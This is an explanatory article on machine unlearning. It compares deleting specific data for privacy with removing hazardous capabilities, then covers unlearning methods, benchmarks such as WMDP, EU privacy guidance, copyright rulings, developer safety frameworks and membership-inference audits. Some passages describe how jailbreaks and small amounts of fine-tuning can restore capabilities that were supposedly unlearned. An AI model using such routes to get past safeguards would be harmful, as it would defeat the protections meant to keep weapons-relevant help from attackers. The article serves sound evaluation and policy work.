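# Proof of Deletion and Resistance to Attack as Tests of Machine Unlearning

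## Two reasons to make a model forget

Machine unlearning is the practice of changing a trained machine-learning model so that it no longer reflects certain training data, or no longer has certain abilities. Yinzhi Cao and Junfeng Yang coined the term in 2015. Privacy law drove most of the early research, above all the European Union's "right to be forgotten", which lets people demand that a company delete their personal data. The term later came to cover other aims. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) lists removing toxic language, copyrighted novels, planted backdoors and knowledge that could help someone build a weapon.

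Suppose a developer trains a language model on text from the web. The text includes a blog post in which a woman describes, under her own name, a rare illness and what the drugs did to her. It also includes a virology paper on rebuilding viruses from their genetic sequence. The woman asks the developer to remove her post from the model. The developer's safety team wants a model that cannot help anyone make a dangerous virus, and the paper is one of the documents that worry them. Both requests are called unlearning, and an engineer might well use the same algorithm for both. But the woman wants to know whether her post still influences the model, while the safety team wants to know whether the model can still help someone make a dangerous virus, whichever documents it learned from.

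### Why deleting the file is not enough

A language model consists of weights, billions of numbers that together turn a stretch of text into a prediction of what comes next. During training, a program feeds in text, measures how badly the model predicted each next word, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this an enormous number of times. The woman's post contributed to a few of those adjustments, and every later adjustment started from weights that her post had already changed, so its effect isn't stored in any one place. Deleting the file from the developer's disk doesn't change the weights.

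*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) bases its critique of the field on the fact that nobody can find one training example in a model's weights and delete it, as they could with a record in a database. *Machine Unlearning in 2024* (Liu, 2024) compares training data to a cheesecake that Bob has eaten and can no longer give back to Alice.

The developer can, however, train a new model from scratch without the post, and the field's standard terms are based on this option. The forget set is the data, or the sample of unwanted knowledge, that the model should unlearn (here, the post). The retain set is the data or abilities that should stay unchanged. The retrained reference, also called the "oracle" or "gold standard", is a model trained from scratch by the same procedure without the forget set. An unlearned model has retraining equivalence if nobody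 can distinguish it from the retrained reference.

Chance complicates the comparison. Training usually starts from random weights and takes documents in random order, so two runs on identical data end in different weights. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, therefore define unlearning through distributions. If D is the training data and F is the forget set, the strict version requires the models produced by unlearning to have the same probability distribution as models trained on D without F. A looser version lets the distributions differ by a chosen tolerance under a chosen measure of distance (a common choice uses two numbers, epsilon and delta). The distance can concern the weights or only the model's behaviour. Two models can give the same answers to every question an auditor thinks of and still have different weights, so a claim of equivalence means little unless it is clear whether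 it refers to weights or behaviour.

For large language models, the retrained reference is mostly hypothetical. In *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Tan and colleagues (2025) call full retraining generally infeasible because of the scale of the data and outside auditors' lack of access to proprietary corpora. Yoon and colleagues accept substitutes if researchers disclose them, such as the last version of the model saved before the disputed data was added, or a smaller-scale retraining study.

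### One record, or everything on the subject

How much did the post matter to the model? Triantafillou and colleagues borrow a measure from the computer scientist Vitaly Feldman. For a training example x with target output y, the memorization score is

mem(x) = Pr[a model trained on D gives y for x] − Pr[a model trained on D without x gives y for x].

Unusual examples score high. If a picture of a cat is labeled "chair", a model is unlikely to predict "chair" for it unless that picture was in the training data. A rare illness linked to a real name is similarly unusual, since a model trained without the post would have little reason to connect the two. Researchers can compute the same difference for another example to measure x's influence on it, called cross-influence. For the post, cross-influence is probably close to zero. An ideal deletion would remove the link between the woman and her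 illness and change almost nothing else.

The virology paper is a harder case because textbooks, reviews and laboratory protocols elsewhere in the corpus cover much the same material. A model retrained without the paper would therefore answer virology questions about as well as the original. If that retrained model is the reference, the correct way to delete the paper may be to leave the original model unchanged. Triantafillou and colleagues draw that conclusion for any forget set that the model has not memorized.

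This doesn't help the safety team. They need a comparison with a topic-filtered model, which is trained from scratch after somebody has removed all the documents found on the hazardous subject, not just the named ones. Triantafillou and colleagues write S for the forget set and S-full for all the training examples that express the unwanted behaviour. S may be only a small sample of S-full, but the unlearned model should still be indistinguishable from one trained on D without S-full. The algorithm therefore has to generalize from the sample to the subject, much as a learning algorithm generalizes from its training examples.

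Nobody can list every member of S-full for "virology that could help build a weapon". Triantafillou and colleagues concede this, and add that there may be no natural list for an ability as general as detecting edges in pictures. The boundary of a subject is also partly a policy choice. Yoon and colleagues ask whether making a model forget bomb-making covers only step-by-step instructions or also the chemistry behind them. In practice, the forget set often serves as a description of the subject. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026), for example, starts from two published models and unlearns a benchmark's collection of hazardous-topic papers, with Wikitext, a body of Wikipedia articles, as the retain set. The forget set in such work may never have been in the training data.

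Researchers agree more on this distinction than on what to call it. Yoon and colleagues would reserve "machine unlearning" for deleting specified data. Triantafillou and colleagues call that "untraining" and use "unlearning" for removing a whole subject. Liu calls the two goals access revocation and model correction, and thinks that revocation may require proof, while good empirical results are enough for correction. That lower standard is easier to accept for rude language than for virology, where a single successful attack could be what matters.

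Some cases raise both questions. Yoon and colleagues imagine a developer who trains a model, without permission, on mathematical solutions generated by another company's model. The forget set is a definite list of records, but the model mostly gained a general skill from it. If the model refuses to repeat the solutions but keeps the skill, it does not match the retrained reference, which would be worse at mathematics.

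### Removal and suppression

Removal takes away the data's influence on the model's weights. Suppression makes unwanted outputs less likely, either through further training or software around the model, such as a filter that blocks certain answers. Bogen and colleagues argue that people who treat the two as interchangeable will be disappointed, because achieving one doesn't achieve the other.

A developer can train the model to decline every question about the woman, but the post's effect on the weights remains and might surface under some unusual prompt. If a statute requires the data to be removed, a refusal probably does not comply. Suppression can even work against her, because a filter that catches her diagnosis may need to contain her name and diagnosis, and the operator would then keep the information she wanted removed.

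Even if the developer retrains without the post, the corpus still holds the stories of many similar patients, so a user who supplies the woman's age, town and symptoms may get a correct guess at her illness. Bogen and colleagues describe a real case of this kind in CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences. It still produces recognizable pictures of Mickey Mouse, because some of those training pictures are personal photographs in which Mickey appears.

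The gap is wider for hazardous knowledge. A student can derive formulas for toxic molecules from high-school chemistry, and few people would want a model that lacks it. Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, warn that a model may rebuild a deleted synthesis route by recombining the harmless knowledge it kept. A user can also paste a virology paper into the prompt and ask for an explanation.

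Bogen and colleagues list five such mismatches. Besides the two failures of substitution, they object that researchers usually test a model's outputs but draw conclusions about its weights, that changing a model cannot control what people do with innocent-looking answers, and that removal and suppression both tend to damage knowledge nobody meant to touch.

This argument relies mostly on examples and first principles, and it shows only that removing data doesn't guarantee that a model won't produce similar outputs. Bogen and colleagues grant that removal may make such outputs less likely. A model that never saw any advanced virology should be a good deal less useful to an attacker than one that saw all of it, though how much less is an empirical question. Bogen and colleagues also suspect that in many disputes people really want suppression. That seems right for the virology paper, provided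 the suppression survives a determined attempt to undo it. For the post, it depends on why the woman asked. Suppression would help a lot if she minds strangers reading about her illness, but not if her objection is that she never agreed to the use of her words.

### Who the adversary is

A deletion audit is any procedure for showing a data owner, regulator or court that named data no longer influence a model. The provider itself may be under suspicion. Retraining costs money, and the provider holds the weights, the corpus and the training logs, so it could announce a deletion that it never carried out. Even an honest provider can have trouble proving that it deleted the data. Liu points to results on "forging", which show that two different datasets can produce the same training steps and therefore the same weights, so the weights alone may not show whether the named data went into them.

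The woman may instead trust the provider but fear an outsider. *MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example close to hers. Anyone who can tell that a patient's record was in a diagnostic model's training data has linked the patient to the disease, even if the model never repeats a word of the record. Membership inference means guessing from a model's behaviour whether it trained on a given record. The outsider may also exploit the deletion process itself. *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* (Cohen, Kohen and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker who controls very few records, requests their deletion, and reconstructs almost the whole dataset from the results. The attack works only for certain computations, but perfect retraining does not prevent it.

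In an adversarial capability test, by contrast, testers try hard to recover a capability the model has supposedly lost. They act as a user who wants help with the virus, and what such a user can do depends on their access to the model.

The provider of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers. Users send prompts, and sometimes pay for a fine-tuning service that trains the model further on examples they supply. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) address this setting in *The WMDP Benchmark*. The provider unlearns the hazardous knowledge before serving the model, so that a user who gets past its refusals (a "jailbreak") finds nothing useful. Approved virologists could still use the original model. The provider can also add filters and change them when they fail.

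Anyone can download an open-weight model, and the provider's filters don't come with it. Bogen and colleagues point out that such a model cannot supply system-level guardrails on its own, so whoever runs it decides whether to build any. That person can also read the model's internal activations or train it on a few more documents. Barez and colleagues cite several studies in which a little fine-tuning restored "unlearned" knowledge. Suppression that works well behind a provider's interface may therefore offer little protection after release. Testers imitate the fine-tuning attack with a relearning test, in which they train the unlearned model further and measure how quickly the capability returns.

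If the model's weights are open, an expert acting for the woman can examine it without asking the provider, but deleting something from the model later won't remove it from the copies already on other people's machines.

A test designed for one adversary can be misleading about the other. Triantafillou and colleagues' argument implies that membership inference might find no trace of the virology paper in a model that retains everything it learned from the rest of the literature.

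### Methods and benchmarks in common use

Retraining a language model takes so much compute that most work uses approximate unlearning, which changes the finished model with less compute but doesn't prove that the result resembles the retrained reference. Three methods are common.

Gradient ascent reverses the ordinary training step, changing the weights so that the model predicts the forget set worse. *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models* (2022) is an early example. The error can grow without limit, and Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) found in *Negative Preference Optimization* that the model soon produces gibberish.

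Negative preference optimization (NPO) is a remedy for the collapse that gradient ascent can cause. It treats each text in the forget set as a rejected answer and minimizes the average of (2/β) · log(1 + (p/p₀)^β), where p is the probability the model now gives the text, p₀ is the probability the original model gave it, and β is a constant the engineer sets. As p falls, that text has less effect on the training updates, so the model approaches collapse exponentially more slowly than under gradient ascent.

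RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) changes a model's activations, the intermediate numbers the model computes on the way to a prediction. It pushes them in a chosen direction when the text is hazardous and keeps the model close to the original when the text is harmless. Li and colleagues, who first called the method CUT, reported that it sharply lowered scores on hazardous questions and mostly preserved general ability.

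Yoon and colleagues classify gradient ascent and NPO as suppression, and methods that distort activations as obfuscation. But the inventors of gradient ascent hoped to reverse training, so the label describes only what the methods guarantee, which may differ from what they sometimes achieve.

Three benchmarks supply most of the scores. *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to the blog post. It contains 200 invented authors with 20 questions each. One question is about the genre Carmen Montenegro mostly writes in; the right answer is historical fiction, and a wrong answer in the same wording says romance. Researchers fine-tune a model on all the authors, make it unlearn 2, 10 or 20 of them, and compute a truth ratio for each question. This ratio is the average probability of several wrong answers divided by the probability of a paraphrased right one, adjusted for length.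 A statistical test then compares these ratios with those of a model that never trained on the forgotten authors. A high p-value counts as good forgetting because it means the test did not detect a difference between the two models. None of the four methods that Maini and colleagues tried reached even 0.05 when forgetting two authors. Because the authors are fictitious, no other document can have taught the model about them, which makes TOFU a cleaner test than any real deletion request. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls it the de facto testbed for language models.

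MUSE uses real text from BBC news articles and the Harry Potter books. One test question is which post the Scottish National Party has appointed the MP Stuart McDonald to (the answer is treasurer). In another kind of test, the tester gives the model the opening of a passage and measures how closely its continuation follows the original. Lee and colleagues also run membership inference and compare the result with that of a retrained model.

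WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, applies to cases like the virology paper. It has roughly 4,000 multiple-choice questions, each with four options, written by specialists in biology, cybersecurity or chemistry. To avoid publishing dangerous knowledge, they wrote questions about its precursors, its components and closely related topics, including methods for reconstructing viruses. Guessing yields 25 per cent, and an unlearning method does well if it brings the model near that figure without hurting its scores on other tests. Li and colleagues read a low score as a sign that the model probably lacks the knowledge an attacker needs, but they warn that a high score does not prove a model dangerous. WMDP does not compare the unlearned model with a retrained one. Such a comparison would hardly help, because a model retrained without the virology paper would probably score about the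 same as before.

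## What privacy law, copyright law and safety rules ask a developer to show

### Erasure under European privacy law

The woman with the blog post would rely on the right to be forgotten, which is Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy statute. The right applies only on certain grounds. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), where Europe's national privacy regulators coordinate their work, lists six in *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026). For example, the organisation may no longer need the data, may have used it unlawfully, or may lack a good enough reason to keep using it after the person objects. Even when a ground applies, the organisation can refuse in some cases, such as to protect freedom of expression, for scientific research or for the defence of legal claims.

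Developers who scrape the web rarely have consent, so they usually rely on "legitimate interest", a legal basis that lets a company use personal data if the person's interests don't outweigh its own. Under the EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), a draft for public consultation, someone who posts on an open blog has more reason to expect others to reuse the post, which helps the developer. But the woman's post is about her health, and companies may process health data only if a specific exception applies. One exception covers data that a person has "manifestly made public", and a signed blog post may well qualify.

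The draft also covers developers who collect health data by accident, if their position resembles that of a search engine. Such a developer should filter the data before collection, delete it from the dataset when someone makes a plausible request, test the model against extraction and filter its outputs. If a diagnosis still appears in an answer, the developer should block it immediately and, in the longer term, consider unlearning. The EDPB adds that unlearning could replace filters or retraining if it can one day "guarantee deletion of specific data from a model".

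For these cases, the regulators would accept suppression for now, because they concede that nobody can easily delete personal data from a trained model. Privacy World's *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026) welcomes this admission but objects that the EDPB does not always adjust its requirements to reflect it. The EDPB has largely done so for deletion, since the draft requires the developer to clean the dataset at once but, for the model, starts with filters and postpones unlearning.

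Article 5(2) of the GDPR, the accountability principle, makes the organisation responsible for showing that it complies. In principle, the woman therefore doesn't have to prove that her post still affects the weights, which she could hardly do from outside. But she may have to supply details that identify her in the data, because a company that has no other need to identify people doesn't have to start doing so for her sake.

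In practice, regulators have mostly looked at paperwork. During 2025, 32 authorities asked organisations how they handle erasure, and 764 organisations replied. The EDPB rated overall compliance "average" and found seven recurring problems, none of which concerned trained models. They included missing written procedures, trouble deleting data from back-ups, and the use of weak anonymisation instead of deletion.

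### Whether weights hold personal data

Article 17 applies to personal data, so a developer might argue that the weights contain none. Hamburg's data protection commissioner took roughly this position in a 2024 discussion paper, arguing that a person's rights apply to a language model's inputs and outputs but not to the stored model. In the same year, Bogen and colleagues treated Article 17's application to models as unsettled.

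The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) states that whether a model trained on personal data is anonymous must be decided case by case. Training can leave personal information "absorbed" in the weights, and encoding it as numbers does not make it anonymous. To call a model anonymous, a developer must show that, for every person in the training data, it is very unlikely that anyone could extract that person's data directly from the model or obtain it through queries, even by accident. The EDPB requires both likelihoods to be "insignificant" but sets no numerical threshold.

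The assessment covers all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. A model on a company's internal network may therefore need less testing than one that anybody can download. Regulators should look at who tested the model, when and how, and at what the developer did to keep personal data out of the corpus. They should also look for attack results, risk assessments and measures such as differential privacy, which limits how much any single record can affect training. Passing a test against known attacks is evidence only of resistance to those attacks. A regulator that can't confirm from the documents that the anonymisation worked may find a breach of Article 5(2), even if nobody has extracted a record.

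The anonymity test is easier to meet than retraining equivalence in one respect, because the model can still count as anonymous if nobody can get anything about the woman out of it, even though her post may have slightly changed billions of weights. It is harder in another respect, because retraining without her post would settle her own case but leave other people's data in the model, any of which could defeat the claim of anonymity.

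The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), also a consultation draft, contain a closer match. Suppose a tester can infer from a model that the woman has her illness. The draft distinguishes inferences that depend on her data from those that depend only on general patterns, such as what people with similar symptoms tend to have. Let D be the original data, D′ the same data without her records, and A the process that turns data into a model. If the tester can make the inference equally well from A(D) and A(D′), it comes from information about the population. If it works only with A(D), the model contains information relating to her.

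A(D′) is the same as the retrained reference. The comparison is narrower than retraining equivalence because it concerns one inference about one person and ignores the rest of the model's behaviour. The EDPB would prefer that the developer trace how the model reached the inference, and treats the comparison as a fallback. If neither is possible, the developer can try to show that general knowledge would have been enough to make the inference. For a large language model, tracing is seldom feasible and retraining is expensive, so many developers would probably rely on that last argument. The EDPB also states that the draft gives no guidance on laws that require erasure. The closest match to the researchers' standard in European privacy guidance is therefore a test of anonymity, which doesn't quite address the woman's question.

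Under the draft, an attack can count as successful even if it works against only one person in a large dataset. But if an attacker guesses the salaries of everyone at a company, gets one right by luck, and cannot tell which, the EDPB would not count that as identification. Membership inference can count if it tells the attacker something about the person.

Anonymity also depends on who holds the data. The EU's Court of Justice accepted in *EDPS v SRB* that the same information can be personal for one organisation and anonymous for another, when only the first can identify the people concerned. A model's weights might therefore be personal data for its developer but not for a customer.

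If a developer trains a model unlawfully but then anonymises it, the EDPB thinks the GDPR no longer applies to running the model, as long as running it involves no other personal data. Regulators can still punish the original training. The woman could therefore win her case about the use of her post while the model stays in service.

These rules may change. The consultation on both drafts ran until 30 October 2026. *EDPB Draft Guidelines on Anonymization and AI Web Scraping Spotlight Re-Identification Risks*, a summary by the vendor Captain Compliance, reports that EU institutions were still negotiating the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that could alter core GDPR concepts.

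### Orders to destroy the model

A European regulator that finds a developer trained a model unlawfully can fine the developer or order it to erase part of the dataset. The EDPB says that if partial erasure isn't possible, the regulator can order the developer to erase the whole dataset or the model itself. Any such order must be proportionate, so the regulator may consider whether retraining would fix the problem, how serious the infringement was, and how much a remedy would cost.

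The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, has already made companies destroy models. It alleged that Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, had misled users about face recognition and had kept photos after people deactivated their accounts. Under a 2021 settlement, the company had to delete the photos, the numerical face descriptions it derived from them without consent, and any models or algorithms it had developed even partly with users' images. It had to confirm the destruction in a statement sworn under penalty of perjury. A 2022 settlement required WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, to destroy algorithms built on data that its Kurbo app had illegally collected from children. In 2023 the pharmacy chain Rite Aid agreed to similar terms over its face recognition system.

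The FTC's remedy, destroying the model, avoids the technical problem of unlearning because nobody needs to measure the influence of a child's records on a model that no longer exists. The company could still have kept a copy. A sworn statement that it did not is weak evidence if the company is dishonest, though whoever signs a false one risks prosecution. The remedy suits a model that its owner can do without or rebuild, but destroying a large general-purpose model because of one blog post would be hard to defend as proportionate under European law.

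### Whether a model is a copy

A copyright owner may have to show that the weights contain a copy of the work, but doesn't have to show that they relate to a person. If the model is itself an infringing copy, filtering its outputs doesn't end the infringement, and a court might order the model destroyed.

GEMA, the German music collecting society, sued OpenAI over song lyrics, and the Munich Regional Court ruled for GEMA in November 2025. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), the court found the lyrics "reproducibly fixed" in the models' parameters and thought it unnecessary to settle how memorisation works in detail. GEMA could extract the lyrics without deceptive prompts. The law firm Hogan Lovells reports that it did not matter that the models hold the lyrics as probability values rather than as a plain copy. German law has an exception for text and data mining, but the court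 confined it to preparing training material. The exception does not cover training the model itself, as Meese (2025) explains in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI*.

The court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics and to stop storing them on infrastructure in Germany. Read literally, the storage order would allow OpenAI to move the model to servers abroad without changing its weights. Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)* notes that the judges recognised that removing training data from a model is hard but still put the obligation on the provider. The firm suggests filters, licences or retraining for future versions. The ruling was still under appeal in August 2026, according to Simmons & Simmons' *GEMA v Suno AI* (2026).

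In July 2026 the same court went further in GEMA's case against Suno, an American company whose software generates songs. PPC Land's *Suno loses GEMA case as Munich court sets 250,000 euro penalty* reports that Suno must stop storing six works, including "Rasputin" and "Daddy Cool", as parameters inside its model. It must also stop offering that model in Germany and stop using the works for training in the United States. Each violation carries a penalty of up to 250,000 euros. This judgment is not final either.

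GEMA's evidence consisted of outputs from Suno's music generator. GEMA's staff and lawyers entered a song's lyrics, title and musical style, but no description of the melody, and repeated the prompt until the output was close to the original. "Atemlos durch die Nacht" took 176 attempts, "Big in Japan" took 124, and the other songs took between 4 and 14. The judges compared the music themselves, refused Suno's requests for expert evidence, and concluded that the model had memorised the songs.

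This infers what the weights contain from how the model behaves, a kind of inference that Bogen and colleagues criticise in unlearning research. Inferring that a song is present is much safer than inferring that it is absent, because a melody that the user didn't supply had to come from somewhere, whereas a test that finds nothing may have stopped too early. Still, after 176 attempts, some resemblance might be luck, and testing a model trained without the song would have shown how often that happens. Chance resemblance is probably extremely rare for a famous and distinctive chorus, but a court could not assume that for a plainer tune.

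The figure of 176 also shows how easily an audit can miss a stored work. If the true chance of a match is 1 in 176 on each attempt and the attempts are independent, an auditor who tries 50 times will find nothing in about three cases out of four, because (175/176)^50 ≈ 0.75. A 95 per cent chance of finding at least one match requires about 526 attempts. Because of the low rate, the court dismissed the claim that Suno was making the songs available on demand, since a user who may need 176 attempts cannot get a song at a time of their choosing. The low rate did not help Suno on copying. The court also expected close matches to cause substantial market harm even at that rate, given how many people use the service.

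The High Court in London had reached a different result on 4 November 2025, a week before the OpenAI ruling. It rejected Getty Images' argument that Stable Diffusion, Stability AI's image generator, was an "infringing copy" of its photographs. According to The Decoder's *German court deepens the split on AI and copyright*, the court's view was that the weights hold learned patterns and features and do not contain the works. Getty obtained permission to appeal, but PPC Land noted in August 2026 that no appeal court in either country had yet decided the question.

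The London and Munich rulings do conflict, but less than the headlines suggest. The London court made a finding of fact about one image generator, while the Munich judges had recognisable lyrics and songs in front of them. They wrote in the Suno judgment that "Not all models memorize their training data." An English court might find that a model's weights store a song if the model reliably reproduced it, and a Munich court might clear a model that nobody could induce to reproduce anything. The outcome in both places may therefore depend on evidence of memorisation. Showing that a work influenced the weights, which is what retraining equivalence concerns, would not be enough by itself.

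American courts have so far concentrated on fair use, the doctrine that permits some copying without a licence. In book authors' suit against Meta over its Llama models, the court did not analyse whether weights are copies, as Taylor Wessing observes. The court considered memorisation only as a possible harm to the market for the books, and found little proof of it. In book authors' case against Anthropic, the judge held that training was fair use but that downloading pirated books was not. Anthropic then agreed in 2025 to pay at least 1.5 billion dollars in a settlement that required it to destroy the pirated files but not its models. The New York Times's 2023 complaint against OpenAI and Microsoft sought the destruction of GPT models as well as training sets. US copyright law lets courts order the destruction of infringing copies, so that request depends partly on whether a model counts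 as an infringing copy.

### Evidence that a dangerous capability is absent or contained

No individual has a right to demand that a developer remove knowledge of virology from a model. Developers answer to regulators and, under voluntary safety frameworks, largely to themselves. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to conduct and document adversarial testing and to reduce "systemic risks", which include help with biological weapons. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, completed in July 2025, gives providers a voluntary way to show compliance.

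A provider that signs the code decides in advance how much risk it will accept, tests the model against that level with a safety margin, and reports the results to the European Commission's AI Office. Its testers should try as hard to draw out dangerous capabilities as realistic attackers would. The model's safeguards should withstand jailbreaks and fine-tuning attacks, depending on how the provider releases the model.

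The code's open-ended list of example safeguards includes filtering the training data, staged access and training the model to refuse, but it does not name unlearning. The code illustrates data filtering with undesirable habits, such as reasoning that misrepresents how the model reached its answer, rather than with weapons knowledge. A provider could cite removing virology papers as a safeguard, but would still have to test what the finished model can do.

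Companies' safety frameworks go into more detail, but the companies write these themselves and revise them often. One of the two routes in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, as it stood in May 2025, was to show that a model lacked a dangerous capability. The company's researchers had to assume that attackers might jailbreak the model or steal its weights, test versions without the safety training that could hide an ability, and show that they still couldn't get useful results. An unlearned model could pass such a test, unlike one that merely refuses, but presumably only if further training by a thief didn't restore the removed knowledge.

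The other route was to accept that the capability might exist and contain it. Testers then had to show that realistic attackers were very unlikely to consistently extract information that would greatly help them cause a catastrophe. In May 2025 Anthropic applied this stricter protection to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had crossed the company's threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, though it had not confirmed this.

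The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework likewise treated capability and safeguards separately. A model reached the "High" level in biology if it could give novices meaningful help in creating a known threat. Before deploying such a model, OpenAI had to conclude, after an internal review, that its safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. Neither company required unlearning.

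### Standards of proof

European privacy law and Anthropic's 2025 policy both require a developer that can't demonstrate safety to act as if the danger is there. In the Munich copyright cases, the burden fell first on GEMA, which had to produce the lyrics or the songs. If an auditor tries 50 prompts and finds nothing, a copyright owner may therefore have no case, but a developer that wants to call its model anonymous has shown only that those 50 prompts failed.

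The rules also differ on what counts as a failure. Anthropic's word "consistently" allows for an isolated bad answer, partly because an attacker needs many correct answers in a row to build a weapon. There is less reason for leniency in privacy and copyright law, since a single answer can reveal the woman's diagnosis or reproduce a chorus. However, the safety tests assume a more determined attacker. None of these rules requires the distribution of weights to match that of a retrained reference.

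| Claimant | Claim | Acceptable evidence | Tolerance for a single failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person seeking erasure under the GDPR | The developer should erase her data | Records of deletion from the dataset; for health data collected by accident, the 2026 draft also accepts filters and monitoring for now | Low: the developer must block a leak immediately |
| European privacy regulator | Nobody can obtain personal data from a model described as anonymous | Design documents and attack tests; for a disputed inference, a comparison with a model built without the person's data | Very low: success against one person can be enough, unless the attacker cannot tell a correct guess from a wrong one |
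| FTC | A company must not keep a model built on unlawfully held data | Destruction of data and model, confirmed under oath in the Everalbum case | None: keeping the model breaches the order |
| Copyright owner in Munich | The weights contain a copy of the work | Recognisable outputs from simple prompts | Very low: one match in 176 attempts supported a finding of copying |
| Copyright owner in London | The model is an infringing copy | Proof that the weights store the work; learned patterns are not enough | Unsettled: the court found no stored copies |
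| Authors in the Anthropic settlement | The company must not keep pirated books | Destruction of the files, with no change to the models | None for the files; the settlement set no test for the models |
| EU AI Office | The provider has kept systemic risk to an acceptable level | Adversarial evaluations, safeguards and a safety margin, set out in a report | Depends on the severity of the risk and the level the provider has set |
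| Developer's own reviewers, under Anthropic's 2025 policy | A dangerous capability is absent or contained | Failed attempts to elicit it without safety training, or attack tests of the safeguards | Some for isolated answers; little for a method that works consistently |

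## Membership inference as a test of deletion

If the developer tells the woman that its model has forgotten her post, its evidence will probably be a membership inference test. Auditors commonly count a record as forgotten when such a test fails to detect it. Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026) criticize this practice in *SMI*.

### From a loss to a verdict

The test gives each text a score, usually based on the loss, or prediction error. A text's loss is the average of −log p over its words, where p is the probability the model gave each word based on the words before it. The loss is about 0.69 if the model gives every word a probability of one half, and about 2.3 if it gives every word a probability of one tenth. Training lowers the loss on the training texts, so a low loss suggests that a text was among them.

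Early attacks applied one loss threshold to every record and classed everything below it as a member, as Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) recount in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*. This misclassifies some records because some texts are easier to predict than others. A standard copyright notice gets a low loss from almost any model, whereas the woman's post, with its rare drug names, may get a high loss even from a model that trained on it. Testers therefore calibrate the score for difficulty. A simple way is to divide the text's loss by its loss under a second model that never trained on it.

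The tester also needs comparison records that the model never trained on. The tester scores both groups and computes the AUC, the chance that a random record from the forget set scores above a random comparison record. An AUC of 0.5 means that the score doesn't separate the groups, which developers take as a sign of forgetting. An AUC of 0.1 is as revealing as 0.9, since anyone can reverse the ranking.

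*Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* (2026) points out that an attacker wants this test to succeed, while a developer checking its own deletion wants it to fail. The developer therefore has a reason to prefer a weak test, and a weak test can still have a reasonable average accuracy. In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) trained an image classifier on 25,000 pictures from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, and kept another 25,000 as non-members. The plain loss test was right about 60 per cent of the time overall. But it was right only 48 per cent of the time for the 1 per cent of pictures with the lowest loss, which it rates as most likely to be members. It was always right for the 1 per cent with the highest loss, which it classed as non-members.

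That could help to prove deletion, which requires proof of non-membership, except that gradient ascent and NPO work by raising the loss on the forget set. In an ordinary model, a very high loss is good evidence that the picture was not in the training data. In a model unlearned this way, it may show only that the engineer ran the unlearning algorithm.

Carlini and colleagues recommend measuring a test's true-positive rate (the share of members it flags) at a very low false-positive rate (the share of non-members it flags by mistake). When they allowed one false flag per 1,000 non-members, the loss test flagged no members.

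### A separate yardstick for each record

Their own method, the likelihood ratio attack (LiRA), compares a record only with itself. To test a record x, the tester trains many "shadow" models of the same kind as the target on random samples of similar data, half of them with x and half without. For a classifier, the tester takes the probability p that each shadow model gives to the right answer for x, and converts it to log(p/(1−p)), which spreads the values into something close to a bell curve. One curve fits the models trained with x and another fits the models trained without it. The tester then computes the same value s for the target model and divides the height of the first curve at s by the height of the second:

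Λ(x) = N(s; μ_in, σ²_in) / N(s; μ_out, σ²_out)

Here μ and σ² are the mean and variance of each curve. Suppose a record's values average −1 in models trained with it and −3 in models trained without it, each with a standard deviation of 1. If the target's value is −1.5, then Λ is e, or about 2.7, so that value is 2.7 times as likely if the target trained on the record. A single threshold for all records might have missed this evidence, since −1.5 would be a poor prediction for an easier record.

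With 256 shadow models and one false flag allowed per 1,000 non-members, LiRA identified 8.4 per cent of members on CIFAR-10 and 27.6 per cent on CIFAR-100, a harder dataset with more categories. The loss test identified none on either. Average accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 59.4 per cent for the loss test and 63.8 per cent for LiRA, so the average shows only a modest improvement. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) says LiRA is still widely regarded as the best attack at very low false-positive rates when the tester sees only a model's outputs.

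Training the shadow models for LiRA takes a lot of compute, especially for language models. For *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 models with between 10 million and 1 billion weights, using 128 shadow models for each attack. When the target had trained on each text once, with an amount of text suited to its size, the AUC stayed below 0.7 for every model size and was 0.553 for the largest model. Repetition made texts easier to detect. For a model with 140 million weights, the AUC rose from 0.573 after one pass through the data to 0.797 after ten.

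These figures complicate any deletion audit of a large language model. If the best available attack scores 0.553 before deletion, a score of 0.5 afterwards is weak evidence that the deletion worked. The developer should report both scores and claim little if the drop between them is small.

Auditors can adapt LiRA to unlearning by also running the unlearning algorithm on the shadow models. They then compare models that learned and unlearned a record with models that never trained on it. *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations* (2024) introduced a version called U-LiRA, which beat a standard attack by a large margin on every unlearning algorithm tested. The standard attack used one rule for all records, while U-LiRA made a separate rule for each. A developer who relied on the standard attack would therefore have overstated the privacy of every algorithm.

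### People whom the average hides

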